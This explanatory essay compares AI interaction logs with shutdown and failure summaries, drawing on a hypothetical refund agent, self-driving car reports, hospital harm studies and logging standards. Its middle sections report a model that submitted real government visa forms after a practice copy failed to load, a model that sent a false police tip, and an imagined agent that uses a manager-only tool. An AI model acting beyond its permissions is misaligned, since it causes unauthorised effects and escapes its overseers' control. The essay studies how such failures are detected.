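# What AI interaction logs reveal compared with shutdown and failure summaries

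## What an interaction log holds and what a failure summary holds

An interaction log is a record of everything an AI system received, produced and did in each interaction, whether or not anything went wrong. A failure summary is a short record made only because something went wrong, such as a note that an operator switched the system off, a yearly count of failures, or a report to a regulator. Logs normally stay with the company that runs the system, and outsiders mostly work from summaries. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that two of the main public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, take their cases from news articles and contain no logs.

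### Models, agents and scaffolds

The model at the centre of a modern AI system is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and by itself can only produce text. It becomes part of an agent when developers connect it to software tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps, such as finding an order, checking a policy and sending a payment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) similarly counts a capable language model with access to tools as an agent, but not a bare model.

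A tool call is a model's request to act outside itself. The model writes the request, and the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe a loop that may run for a handful of calls or thousands of steps. The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished, or when the run hits a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap.

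Many models also write text while working out what to do. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is one of the most useful parts of a log because it can reveal a plan before any action does. However, Ezell and colleagues note that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

A full interaction log, which Ezell and colleagues call an activity log, includes the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning traces, the actions and the replies. They want the same record for every component of the scaffold, with timestamps and identifiers, because the fault may lie outside the model. For example, a coding agent can fail to fix a bug because the scaffold did not pass on all the error messages.

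A transcript is the part of a log that covers one run or conversation, in order. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also calls a transcript a "trace" or "trajectory", and calls a scaffold a "harness".

### One run, two records

The following case is invented. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The scaffold blocks any refund that would take the total for one conversation above $200. A customer asks for the money back on one order, a $40 kettle that arrived broken. The agent refunds three orders, tries to refund a fourth and hits the limit. The shop's system then writes a shutdown record, which is a failure summary stating that a system stopped or a human took over, usually with a time and a reason. Here it is in full:

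> 3 March, 14:02. Refund agent, run 5521, stopped automatically. Reason: $200 spending limit.

The transcript of the same run has eight steps.

| Step | Time | What the transcript holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Input: the shop's standing instructions, the list of tools, and the customer's message about order 1182, the broken kettle |
| 2 | 14:02:11 | Tool call to find the customer's orders. Result: 1182 ($40), 1175 ($65), 1169 ($80) and 1160 ($50) |
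| 3 | 14:02:15 | Tool call to fetch the refund policy. Result: a page telling staff to refund "all affected orders" after a report of damage |
| 4 | 14:02:21 | Reasoning trace: the model treats all four orders on the list as "affected" and plans four refunds |
| 5 | 14:02:24 | Tool call to refund order 1182. Result: accepted, total $40 |
| 6 | 14:02:27 | Tool call to refund order 1175. Result: accepted, total $105 |
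| 7 | 14:02:30 | Tool call to refund order 1169. Result: accepted, total $185 |
| 8 | 14:02:33 | Tool call to refund order 1160. The scaffold rejects it, because the total would reach $235, and ends the run |

The safeguard worked in the sense that it saved the shop $50, but $145 had already gone out on orders the customer never mentioned. Someone with only the shutdown record would probably conclude only that it worked. Kirgis and colleagues list similar mistakes from tests of real agents, in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

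The two records answer different questions, and some questions defeat both.

| Question | Shutdown record | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| When did the run stop, and what stopped it? | 14:02, the spending limit | The same, to the second |
| How many orders did the agent refund, and for how much? | Cannot tell | Three, for $185 |
| Which of them had the customer asked about? | Cannot tell | Only order 1182 |
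| Where did the run first go wrong? | Cannot tell | Step 4, after the loosely worded policy in step 3 |
| Did the customer get a reply? | Cannot tell | None before the run ended |
| Did the customer receive the extra money and keep it? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| How serious was the mistake, and what did the shop change? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Shutdown records are still useful because a manager can count a year's worth of entries in a spreadsheet within minutes, and because the entries contain nothing about the customer.

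### Selection and compression

A summary loses information through selection, which leaves out some events entirely, and through compression, which drops details from the events that remain.

Selection is the harder loss to notice, because a reader of failure summaries sees no sign of the events that were left out. Suppose the customer had placed three orders instead of four. The model would make the same mistake and the shop would lose the same $145, but the total would stop at $185, the run would end normally, and no failure summary would exist. If the shop had instead set its limit at $250, all four refunds would go through and the loss would be larger, again with no summary. Under the original limit, a customer's proper return of a $240 armchair would trigger a summary and count in the shop's failure statistics. The size of the payout triggers the record, and it is only loosely connected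 to whether the agent made a mistake. Other safeguards would select other events. The sample refund test in Anthropic's guide checks that a refund is no larger than $100, and each of the three refunds here would pass.

A record's capture rate is the share of all real failures that it includes. Failure summaries alone are not enough to calculate this rate, because they include only the failures that someone or something caught.

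California's rules for self-driving cars show how much depends on the trigger. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies testing such cars had to report each "disengagement" in a yearly summary. The rule defined this as a switch-off of the autonomous mode after the technology failed or because safety required it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since replaced the rule. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department complains of "overreporting" of routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. Under the new rule a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. A test driver who takes the wheel as a precaution, with the system working normally, may therefore have produced a record under the old regime and will produce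 none under the new one. The driving is identical. (The old definition was itself narrower than the department's later description of it, which has it covering *any* deactivation, so companies may well have differed in what they sent in.)

The same reports are also an example of compression. For each disengagement, the old rule asked for the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what initiated the switch-off, and a plain-language description of the facts behind it. This is much more than the refund agent's single line, but it still reduces a stretch of driving to a few fields. The companies also had to report the miles each car drove each month. Failure summaries usually lack this kind of information about the time when nothing went wrong. The cars drove more than 9 million miles in total in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026).

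Summaries make different events look alike. The shop's line about the spending limit fits the misread policy, the armchair and an outright fraud. Kirgis and colleagues criticize tests that record only pass or fail for the same reason. An agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a branch of a code repository. Longer summaries do this too. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking led to one and a misidentified stop sign led to the other, but a standard classification could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

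Failure summaries sometimes leave out details deliberately. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an incident report covering several cases, omits the names of the affected organisations and some of the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are reasonable, but the omissions leave readers with less to check.

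The two losses need different fixes. Adding more fields to the form, or a run number that links to the transcript, will reduce compression. Neither helps with an event that never produced a form. To catch those events, the organisation has to broaden the criteria for filing a form or review runs that seemed to go well, and it can review those runs only if it kept the logs.

Logs can also lose information in both of these ways. Chan and colleagues describe logging at several levels of detail, and the coarser versions keep only samples, high-level summaries or actions above a threshold of significance. What a log contains also depends on who keeps it. The company running the agent can in principle record everything, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach it. In the refund case, the payment company's log would contain three valid refunds but not the customer's message,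 so nothing in it would look wrong.

### What only a summary holds

The transcript of run 5521 ends at 14:02:33. Suppose that three days later the shop's manager writes an incident report, a written account of one harmful or unauthorised event. The customer had telephoned about the extra $145. The manager let the customer keep it and rated the event as minor. An engineer reworded the policy page and changed the refund tool so that it accepts only the order number in the customer's message. The interaction log contains none of these details, and extra logging on the agent's side could not have recorded them.

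First, the log doesn't record effects outside the system, and it can even mislead readers about them. In an example from Anthropic's testing guide, an agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

A real case from 2026 has the same structure with higher stakes. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic's records could establish what the model sent, but the State Department had to establish that its systems were never compromised. That nobody processed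 the applications was also a fact about the department's work, not the model's.

A summary can also judge severity. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found of this and similar kinds had "minimal real-world impact", and ranked them well below the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. A regulator sorting hundreds of reports needs rankings like this. But the company whose model misbehaved made this judgment, and because its published account withholds detail, outsiders can check it only where someone else has commented publicly, as the State Department did.

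A failure summary can also record what people did and when. In another episode that Hoefer describes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. The time between an event and the responsible organisation noticing it is the detection delay. An interaction log can date the start of that delay to the second, but it doesn't record when people noticed the event, their decision to notify the police, or any remedy that followed.

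### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event where an AI system caused harm or did something nobody had authorised. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not. With a limit of $100, the scaffold would have blocked the refund agent's second payment. The plan would have been just as wrong, but the run would have been a near miss because no money would have been wrongly paid out.

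Official definitions differ on whether an incident requires harm. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, according to its explainer *Name it to tame it*. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" by the agent's uninstructed actions, whether or not they affect anyone outside. The visa applications look like an incident under the US definition, as Hoefer argues, but are arguably only a hazard under the OECD's, because no application went any further.

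Definitions of an incident can differ even within one organization. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, proposed two working definitions for the US standards institute NIST. An attack *on* an AI system counts as an incident if it puts the system in imminent jeopardy. Misuse or malfunction *of* an AI system counts only if it caused harm. A near miss can therefore be an incident if it was an attack, but not if it was a malfunction.

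These choices determine which events a summary includes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how far a risk has turned into harm as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Two companies with identical logs could correctly report quite different numbers of incidents if one reports only harm and the other includes near misses.

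## What shutdown and failure counts leave out

The number of failures in a company's records depends on how often people use the system, how often it really fails, and what share of those failures somebody or something catches:

> reported count = interactions × true failure rate × capture rate

Someone who has only the count cannot calculate any of the three factors. The company usually also knows the number of interactions, but with both numbers it can calculate only the product of the other two factors.

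### Fewer reports, more failures

Suppose the shop with the refund agent runs it 100,000 times a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True failure rate | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| True failures | 500 | 750 |
| Capture rate | 10% | 4% |
| Failure reports | 50 | 30 |

Failures rise by half, but reports fall by 40%, to 30. A statistical test won't prevent the manager from misreading this drop, because a drop this large would occur only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. The manager can correctly conclude that reports have fallen, and then wrongly conclude that the agent has improved. If the manager knows only that between 4% and 10% of failures are reported, 30 reports could mean anywhere from 300 to 750 failures.

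Capture can drop for dull reasons. The shop might raise the agent's spending limit, or move the employee who used to read complaints.

A change in the number of interactions can also outweigh changes in the other two terms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles on US roads in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Over the same period, incidents involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. These figures imply roughly 540 incidents in 2024 and 1,010 in 2025, so the count nearly doubled even though the risk per mile fell by more than two-fifths.

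Even that fall may partly reflect a change in what companies had to report. Companies report crashes of self-driving cars to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until NHTSA amended the order in June 2025 to raise the reporting threshold, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an announcement from IIHS, a US road safety institute. If the framework's incidents come from these federal reports, as seems likely, some of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 is due to the rule change.

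Dividing incidents by miles driven helps only when both cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from many places, recorded in the AI Incident Database, by 23.4 million miles driven in California alone, which gave 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper warns about this mismatch. Over time, the raw count rose slightly and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was distinguishable from no trend.

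### Failures that stop nothing

Some failures have a capture rate close to zero because nothing about them triggers a record.

Shutdown and failure counts leave out wrong answers that people accept as right. Suppose a shop's refund agent tells a customer that the shop takes returns for 30 days, when the policy gives 60. The customer believes it and leaves, and the shop records the conversation as resolved. A customer survey would probably miss this error too, because the customers it hurts didn't know the policy.

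An agent can also finish its task by forbidden means. Anthropic's model did this when the practice visa form failed to load and it filed the real one. In the shop, the refund tool might be down for an hour, and the agent might issue store credit through a tool meant for managers. The customer is happy and the run ends normally. Had the scaffold blocked that tool, there would be a record of the attempt. If the only barrier was a sentence in the agent's instructions, breaking the rule leaves no trace outside the interaction log. The weaker the safeguard, then, the cleaner the failure count. (Test scores that record only whether the task got done have the same blind spot.)

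Shutdown and failure counts also leave out faults that happen to do no harm. For example, a shop's AI agent refunds the wrong order, but the customer's card has expired and the bank sends the money back. The same reasoning would cost the shop money with the next customer. A company that counts only losses will learn of this fault after it has lost money, but a search through the logs of ordinary runs could find it earlier.

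### Why failed runs alone cannot show a cause

A natural next step is to look for what the failed runs have in common, but any pattern has to be checked against the runs that did not fail. Say the shop has 10,000 runs in a month, 50 of them failed, and in 40 of the 50 the agent had fetched the loosely worded refund policy. Whether the policy is a likely cause depends on how often the agent also fetched it in the other 9,950 runs.

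| Runs that fetched the page, of 10,000 | Failure rate with the page | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.125% |
| 9,500 | 0.42% | 2% |

The 50 failed runs are the same in every row. In the first row, the runs that fetched the page fail as often as the others; in the second, they fail 16 times as often; and in the third, they fail less often. The shop can work out which row it is in only if it also has a record of the successful runs. Even that record would show only a correlation, so to show that the page causes the failures, someone would have to change the wording and run the same requests again.

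The trigger also biases the sample. The shop's spending limit catches only large payouts, so an analyst who studies only the caught runs will conclude that expensive orders confuse the agent, even if cheaper ones confuse it just as often.

A high share of rear-end collisions in self-driving car statistics does not necessarily mean that the cars are unusually prone to them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, says that 58% of the crashes companies reported to California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, a share it calls disproportionate. But Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that other vehicles hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human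 drivers. Crashes of all kinds were 68% rarer. Being hit from behind therefore made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.9), even though it happened less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types and not their rates, relies on the same arithmetic, in which a type of crash that falls faster than the total shrinks as a share.

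The 58% covers more companies and earlier years than the Waymo figures. It does not show whether those other cars were hit more or less often per mile.

### How much hospital reports miss

Hospitals keep a chart for every patient and separately ask staff to report harm. Researchers can compare the two to measure the capture rate, which is the share of harmful events found in the charts that staff also reported.

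Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of detecting harm to 795 adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. They counted an unintended physical injury if medical care had contributed to it and it required further monitoring, treatment or hospitalization, or killed the patient. The first method was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting. The second used software to scan the codes that hospitals assign at discharge. In the third, the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers searched each chart for "triggers" such as an antidote or an abnormal test result, and investigated further when they found one. A physician had to sign off on the review.

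The three methods together detected 393 events. Chart review found 354 of them, the discharge codes 35 and the voluntary reports 4. The voluntary reports therefore caught only 1% of the events, even though the researchers chose these hospitals because they had strong safety programmes.

Eight of the 393 events ended in death, and staff voluntarily reported none of them. To check the methods against a more complete record, a separate team at one hospital read everything available on each patient, including financial and long-term health records. Chart review had flagged 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one event, and voluntary reporting had flagged none.

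The 1% has several limitations. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the Global Trigger Tool and partly funded the study. Their broad definition of harm included injuries that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not have considered reportable. Charts can also miss events, and the researchers expected the true number of events to be higher still. Oddly, 354, 35 and 4 add up to exactly 393, so no event appears under two methods. Taken literally, this means chart review missed all four events that staff reported.

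Reading the full record is also inexact. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* applied two chart review methods to the same 350 orthopaedic admissions in Sweden and needed an extra round of review for events that only one method had found.

Later studies agree that reports miss a great deal, but their estimates differ. The *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which put voluntary reporting at about 4% of what trigger-based review finds. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general put the figure at 14% for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

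The same office, HHS OIG, repeated the exercise in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes the design. An earlier investigation had followed 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and identified 299 harm events. The inspector general surveyed the hospitals about these events and got answers on 266, from 154 hospitals. The hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 and had definitely recorded only about a third. For the other 16%, the answer was unclear.

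Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported 5 of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A regulator relying on those mandatory reports would have learned of 5 of the 266 events.

Hospitals may have become better at recording harm between the two reports, but the definition of "captured" may also have widened, since the 2025 figure includes surveillance systems other than incident reporting. If a hospital's capture rate rose from 14% to 35% while it harmed the same number of patients, its failure count would be two and a half times as high, and a board that punished the hospital for the increase would be punishing it for keeping better records.

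The hospital percentages do not transfer to AI, because a hospital report exists only if a busy person fills in a form, while a scaffold can write a shutdown record automatically every time. But automation raises the capture rate only for events set up to trigger a record. HHS OIG found that in many of the cases hospitals missed, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Software built on a narrow definition would miss the same events more consistently.

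### California's disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports are probably the longest-running public shutdown record for any AI system. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars filed one every year until the state dropped the requirement in April 2026. Each report covered the twelve months to the end of November. The California Code of Regulations required a plain-language description of each disengagement, including factors such as weather, traffic and roadworks.

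Because the companies reported miles driven as well as failures, anyone could calculate a failure rate. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) put Waymo and Cruise, then the two largest testers, at around 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles over the two years to November 2019. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares the best company's 2019 rate, 76 disengagements per million miles, with 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States. These figures measure different things, because a test driver may take over when no crash was coming, and a car may crash before anyone takes over.

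Comparing one company's disengagement rate with another's is not much more reliable. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that the reports were never designed for this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies chose their own cars, routes and testing strategies. A disengagement rate therefore reflects the roads as well as the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the rate can also fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed, and that a company can change the threshold at which the car hands over control. A company could therefore improve its figure by testing on empty roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel, even though waiting would make the testing more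 dangerous.

The reports also left out a lot of driving. They excluded simulation, private roads and testing in other states. More importantly, they excluded cars operating under a deployment permit, which companies need to charge the public for driverless rides. Services therefore dropped out of the record as they grew from experiments into businesses. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies combined drove a little over 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year.

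Once cars had no driver, the typical failure also changed. A driverless car that cannot continue may stop in the road, and the state learned of such stops only from news reports and social media, so its count depended on passers-by. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority argued in a letter that the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stalled car, and many who did notice would not think to call the emergency services.

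A disengagement entry often could not explain the event either. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to indicate, wrongly, that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system switched itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A yearly total includes this as one disengagement among many, even though the shutdown caused the crash. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the state's data do not identify underlying causes, but that access to the test logs could.

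When the California DMV removed disengagement reports, it wrote that they had not "provide[d] meaningful safety insights". The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require other records instead.

| Record | What triggers it | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployment |
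| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Crash | The federal reporting criteria | Testing and deployment |
| Mileage | Every mile driven | Testing and deployment |

An immobilization report also has to include how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

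Software can apply the hard-braking rule to the driving log without anyone judging whether something went wrong, so two companies with the same driving should file the same number of events. The rule will pick up some near misses that no driver would have written down. But it leaves out slower streets, and a car can brake hard for a good reason. The system-failure rule depends on judgement, because someone at the company has to decide whether a driver was reacting to a malfunction or just being careful.

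### Crashes per mile

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles were driven without a crash, which only a full driving record shows. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies publish little or nothing, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

They started from the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024, and most of the work lay in cutting them down.

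| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports in the federal database | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Serious enough that a person would probably have told the police | 159 |
| Of those, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of those, crashes with no human driver | 64 |

The fourth step accounts for underreporting by human drivers. Drivers fail to report around half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of those with injuries, while the companies had to report almost any contact. A direct comparison would therefore have made the companies' vehicles look far worse than they are. To correct for this, the researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the vehicle's costly sensors and company branding. The test is subjective,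 and at least two of the three researchers had to agree. They also consider the method unsustainable as the number of crash reports grows.

Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to figures Smart Cities Dive quotes from the study. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study also found 50 crashes of the more serious kind for Cruise, but without the mileage, we can't tell whether that is an excellent record or a terrible one.

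Waymo estimates that, over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The company gives the first reduction as 841 crashes, which implies about 185 actual crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. IIHS found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, using the earlier and smaller sample, but both analyses use mileage that Waymo supplied. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the organisation with the best data often has the most at stake in the result. They favour independent replication and controlled access to the data, and do not suggest that outsiders should dismiss what operators publish.

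A crash rate is still a narrow measure because it leaves out the stalled cars in San Francisco unless someone crashes into one. The mileage corrects the first term of the formula. An AI company could make the same correction to its failure counts by publishing the number of conversations or agent runs beside them, without releasing any transcripts.

### What counts are good for

Collecting and reading counts takes less work than reviewing charts. Classen and colleagues explain that the institute behind the Global Trigger Tool developed it because older forms of review were too labour-intensive for routine use. Even the newer method needs two or three trained reviewers and a physician, whereas one person can add up reports in an afternoon.

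Shutdown and failure counts also let outsiders do work that would otherwise be impossible. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* is a statistical study of several companies' cars that uses California's public files, half of which had to be converted by hand from PDFs. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes another analysis of the disengagement reports, which found that automatic disengagements tended to decline as cars gained experience. Automatic disengagements are better to track over time than those initiated by drivers because they don't depend on how nervous a driver is, although they do depend on the company keeping its threshold the same.

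Some events are so conspicuous that nearly all of them must get reported. The federal data for 2021 to 2024 contained no fatal crashes, and Teoh and colleagues assumed that none had gone unreported, because the press would have noticed. Companies also have a legal duty to report qualifying crashes, and IIHS expects them to do so more reliably than ordinary drivers do, since a company that breaks the reporting rules puts its business at risk.

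A regulator can also use reports to spot a problem without knowing what share of such events gets reported. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and that other vehicles had rear-ended them. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled and corrected the software.

Following a trend is harder because the definition has to stay the same. For self-driving cars, it changed twice in under a year: NHTSA raised its crash threshold in June 2025, and California stopped counting disengagements in April 2026. An organisation that has to change a definition can make its old and new figures easier to compare by counting under both definitions for a year. If it has kept its logs, it can also apply the new definition to earlier years.

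## Deciding what to log and making the log trustworthy

An organisation can apply a new definition of failure to past runs only if its logs hold the facts the definition depends on. Suppose the shop decides next year that any refund on an order the customer never mentioned counts as a failure. To count this year's failures under that definition, it needs every customer's message and the order number in every refund call, including those from runs that ended normally. AWS's guidance for people who build agents, *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, lists logging only errors as a common mistake, because the gaps make it harder to reconstruct the full sequence of events.

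### What each field is for

One way to choose the fields is to start from the questions an investigator will ask. The last column of the table compares the answer with the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives log fields standard names so that different programs can share them. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. "Opt-in" means the software leaves the field out unless a developer switches it on.

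| Field | Question that fails without it | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Full model input: instructions, messages, list of tools | What information and orders did the model have? | Opt-in |
| Model output | What did the customer read? | Opt-in |
| Reasoning trace | Where did the plan first go wrong? | No separate field |
| Tool calls with results | Which orders did the agent refund, and on the basis of what policy text? | Tool name recommended, arguments and results opt-in |
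| Model and scaffold versions | Did the failures begin with an update? | Model requested and agent version if available, model that answered recommended |
| Settings | Can an engineer repeat the step under the same conditions? | Mostly recommended |
| Identity and permissions | Whom was the agent acting for, and what was it allowed to do? | Agent identifier where there is one, no field for permissions |
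| Human approvals | Did a person agree to this step? | No field |
| Network traffic | Which outside computers did the agent reach? | Address of the model's server only |
| Timestamps | What happened first, and how long was the detection delay? | Durations by default |
| Joining identifier | Which complaint, agent run and payment belong together? | Conversation identifier if available, tool-call identifier recommended |

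("No field" here refers to the lists of fields for a model call and for a tool call. A developer can always add more.)

The results of tool calls are easy to undervalue, but they preserve what the AI read even if the source later changes. Three days after run 5521, an engineer reworded the shop's refund policy. If the log had kept only the address of the policy page, an investigator who opened it a week later would have read the corrected wording and found no reason for the four refunds.

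Versions and settings matter when an engineer tries to reproduce a fault. A log needs to record both the model the scaffold requested and the model that answered, since the two can differ, and OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and sometimes a seed, a number that fixes the starting point for that randomness. According to OpenTelemetry, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". A repeated run may therefore produce different output, so the log also has to include the original output.

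Without a record of permissions and approvals, an investigator can't tell whether an agent broke a rule or had a person's approval. When the refund agent issues store credit through a tool meant for managers, the transcript shows the call. Whether the call was forbidden depends on what the agent was allowed to do that afternoon, which the shop may have changed since. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to each agent, which could list its permissions, its intended scope and the goals its user has given it. Microsoft documents a log for an agent on the Azure cloud that has a separate type of entry for each time a person approves or rejects a proposed action. Such an entry is more useful if it also records what the person saw before deciding, because an employee who approved "refund for damaged kettle" did not approve four refunds.

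Timestamps from different computers can disagree. In run 5521, the agent sent its refunds three seconds apart. If the payment company's clock runs five seconds slow, merging the two logs by time will place each refund before the agent's request for it. Numbering the entries in sequence preserves the order within one log, but the order between logs depends on the clocks or on an identifier that both logs share.

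That shared identifier is probably the most useful single field for an investigation. In Microsoft's log, a trace identifier follows one request from the user's message through the model calls and tool calls to the reply. It doesn't leave the agent's own system unless the scaffold includes it in requests to outside services. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's identifier could be sent to a tool provider as a simple header, a line of information before the request itself. If the payment company's records included the run number, the shop could ask for every payment from run 5521 and get three. Without it, the shop would have to match payments by amount and time, and on a busy day several customers may get $40 back in the same minute.

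### What the standard leaves out by default

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not record instructions, messages or model answers unless a developer asks for them. This is because the text is often sensitive and large, storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulations, and an organisation may want to give different people access to it than to ordinary operating data.

The record that remains is a tree of timed entries, which OpenTelemetry calls spans. The project's post *Inside the LLM Call* shows a tree from a coding assistant, with an entry for the agent's run at the top and an entry below it for each model call and tool call. Each model call's entry includes the model's name, the reason it stopped, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The post's opening example is an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple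 question. This default record is enough to find out whether the model, a slow tool or a string of retries caused the delay.

With its default settings, a standard logging tool records only the timings of interactions, which are not enough to answer most of the questions in the table. A team that leaves those settings unchanged may wrongly believe that it has an interaction log.

The conventions are also unfinished. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project now keeps the generative AI conventions in a separate repository. TrueFoundry (2026), a software vendor, reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, so field names may still change. An organisation that expects to search several years of logs at once should record the conventions' version in every log entry. Otherwise, a search under a new field name will miss older entries without warning.

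### Metadata, selected content or everything

Run 5521 would look different at each of three logging levels. Here, "metadata" is what OpenTelemetry records by default, "selected content" adds the arguments and results of tool calls, and "full content" is the whole transcript.

| Question about run 5521 | Metadata only | Selected content | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many refunds did the agent try to make? | Four | Four | Four |
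| How much did it pay out? | Cannot tell | $185 | $185 |
| Which order had the customer asked about? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | 1182 |
| Why did it refund the others? | Cannot tell | The policy text suggests a reason | The reasoning trace gives the model's own account |
| What would a thief learn from the record? | Very little about the customer | What the customer bought and got back | Everything the customer wrote |

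Metadata suits organisations that must keep as little as possible. It shows the number of interactions and can reveal loops, slow tools and sudden changes in use. Some business customers insist that providers keep little more than this. Chan and colleagues describe providers that offer not to log what customers send, while still checking it for abuse as it passes through. Checking without storing finds only problems that somebody can recognise on the spot, because nobody can go back to look for a fault they learned about later.

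Logging selected content is a good compromise when the harm an agent can do would come through a few tools. Microsoft's log roughly follows this approach. It records the input and output of every tool call, but the fields Microsoft lists for a model call give its size and not its text. For the shop, a complete record of payments would cover most of the money at risk. But somebody has to choose what to log before the failure happens. The wrong answer about the 30-day return period involved no tool call, so a log at this level would have missed it.

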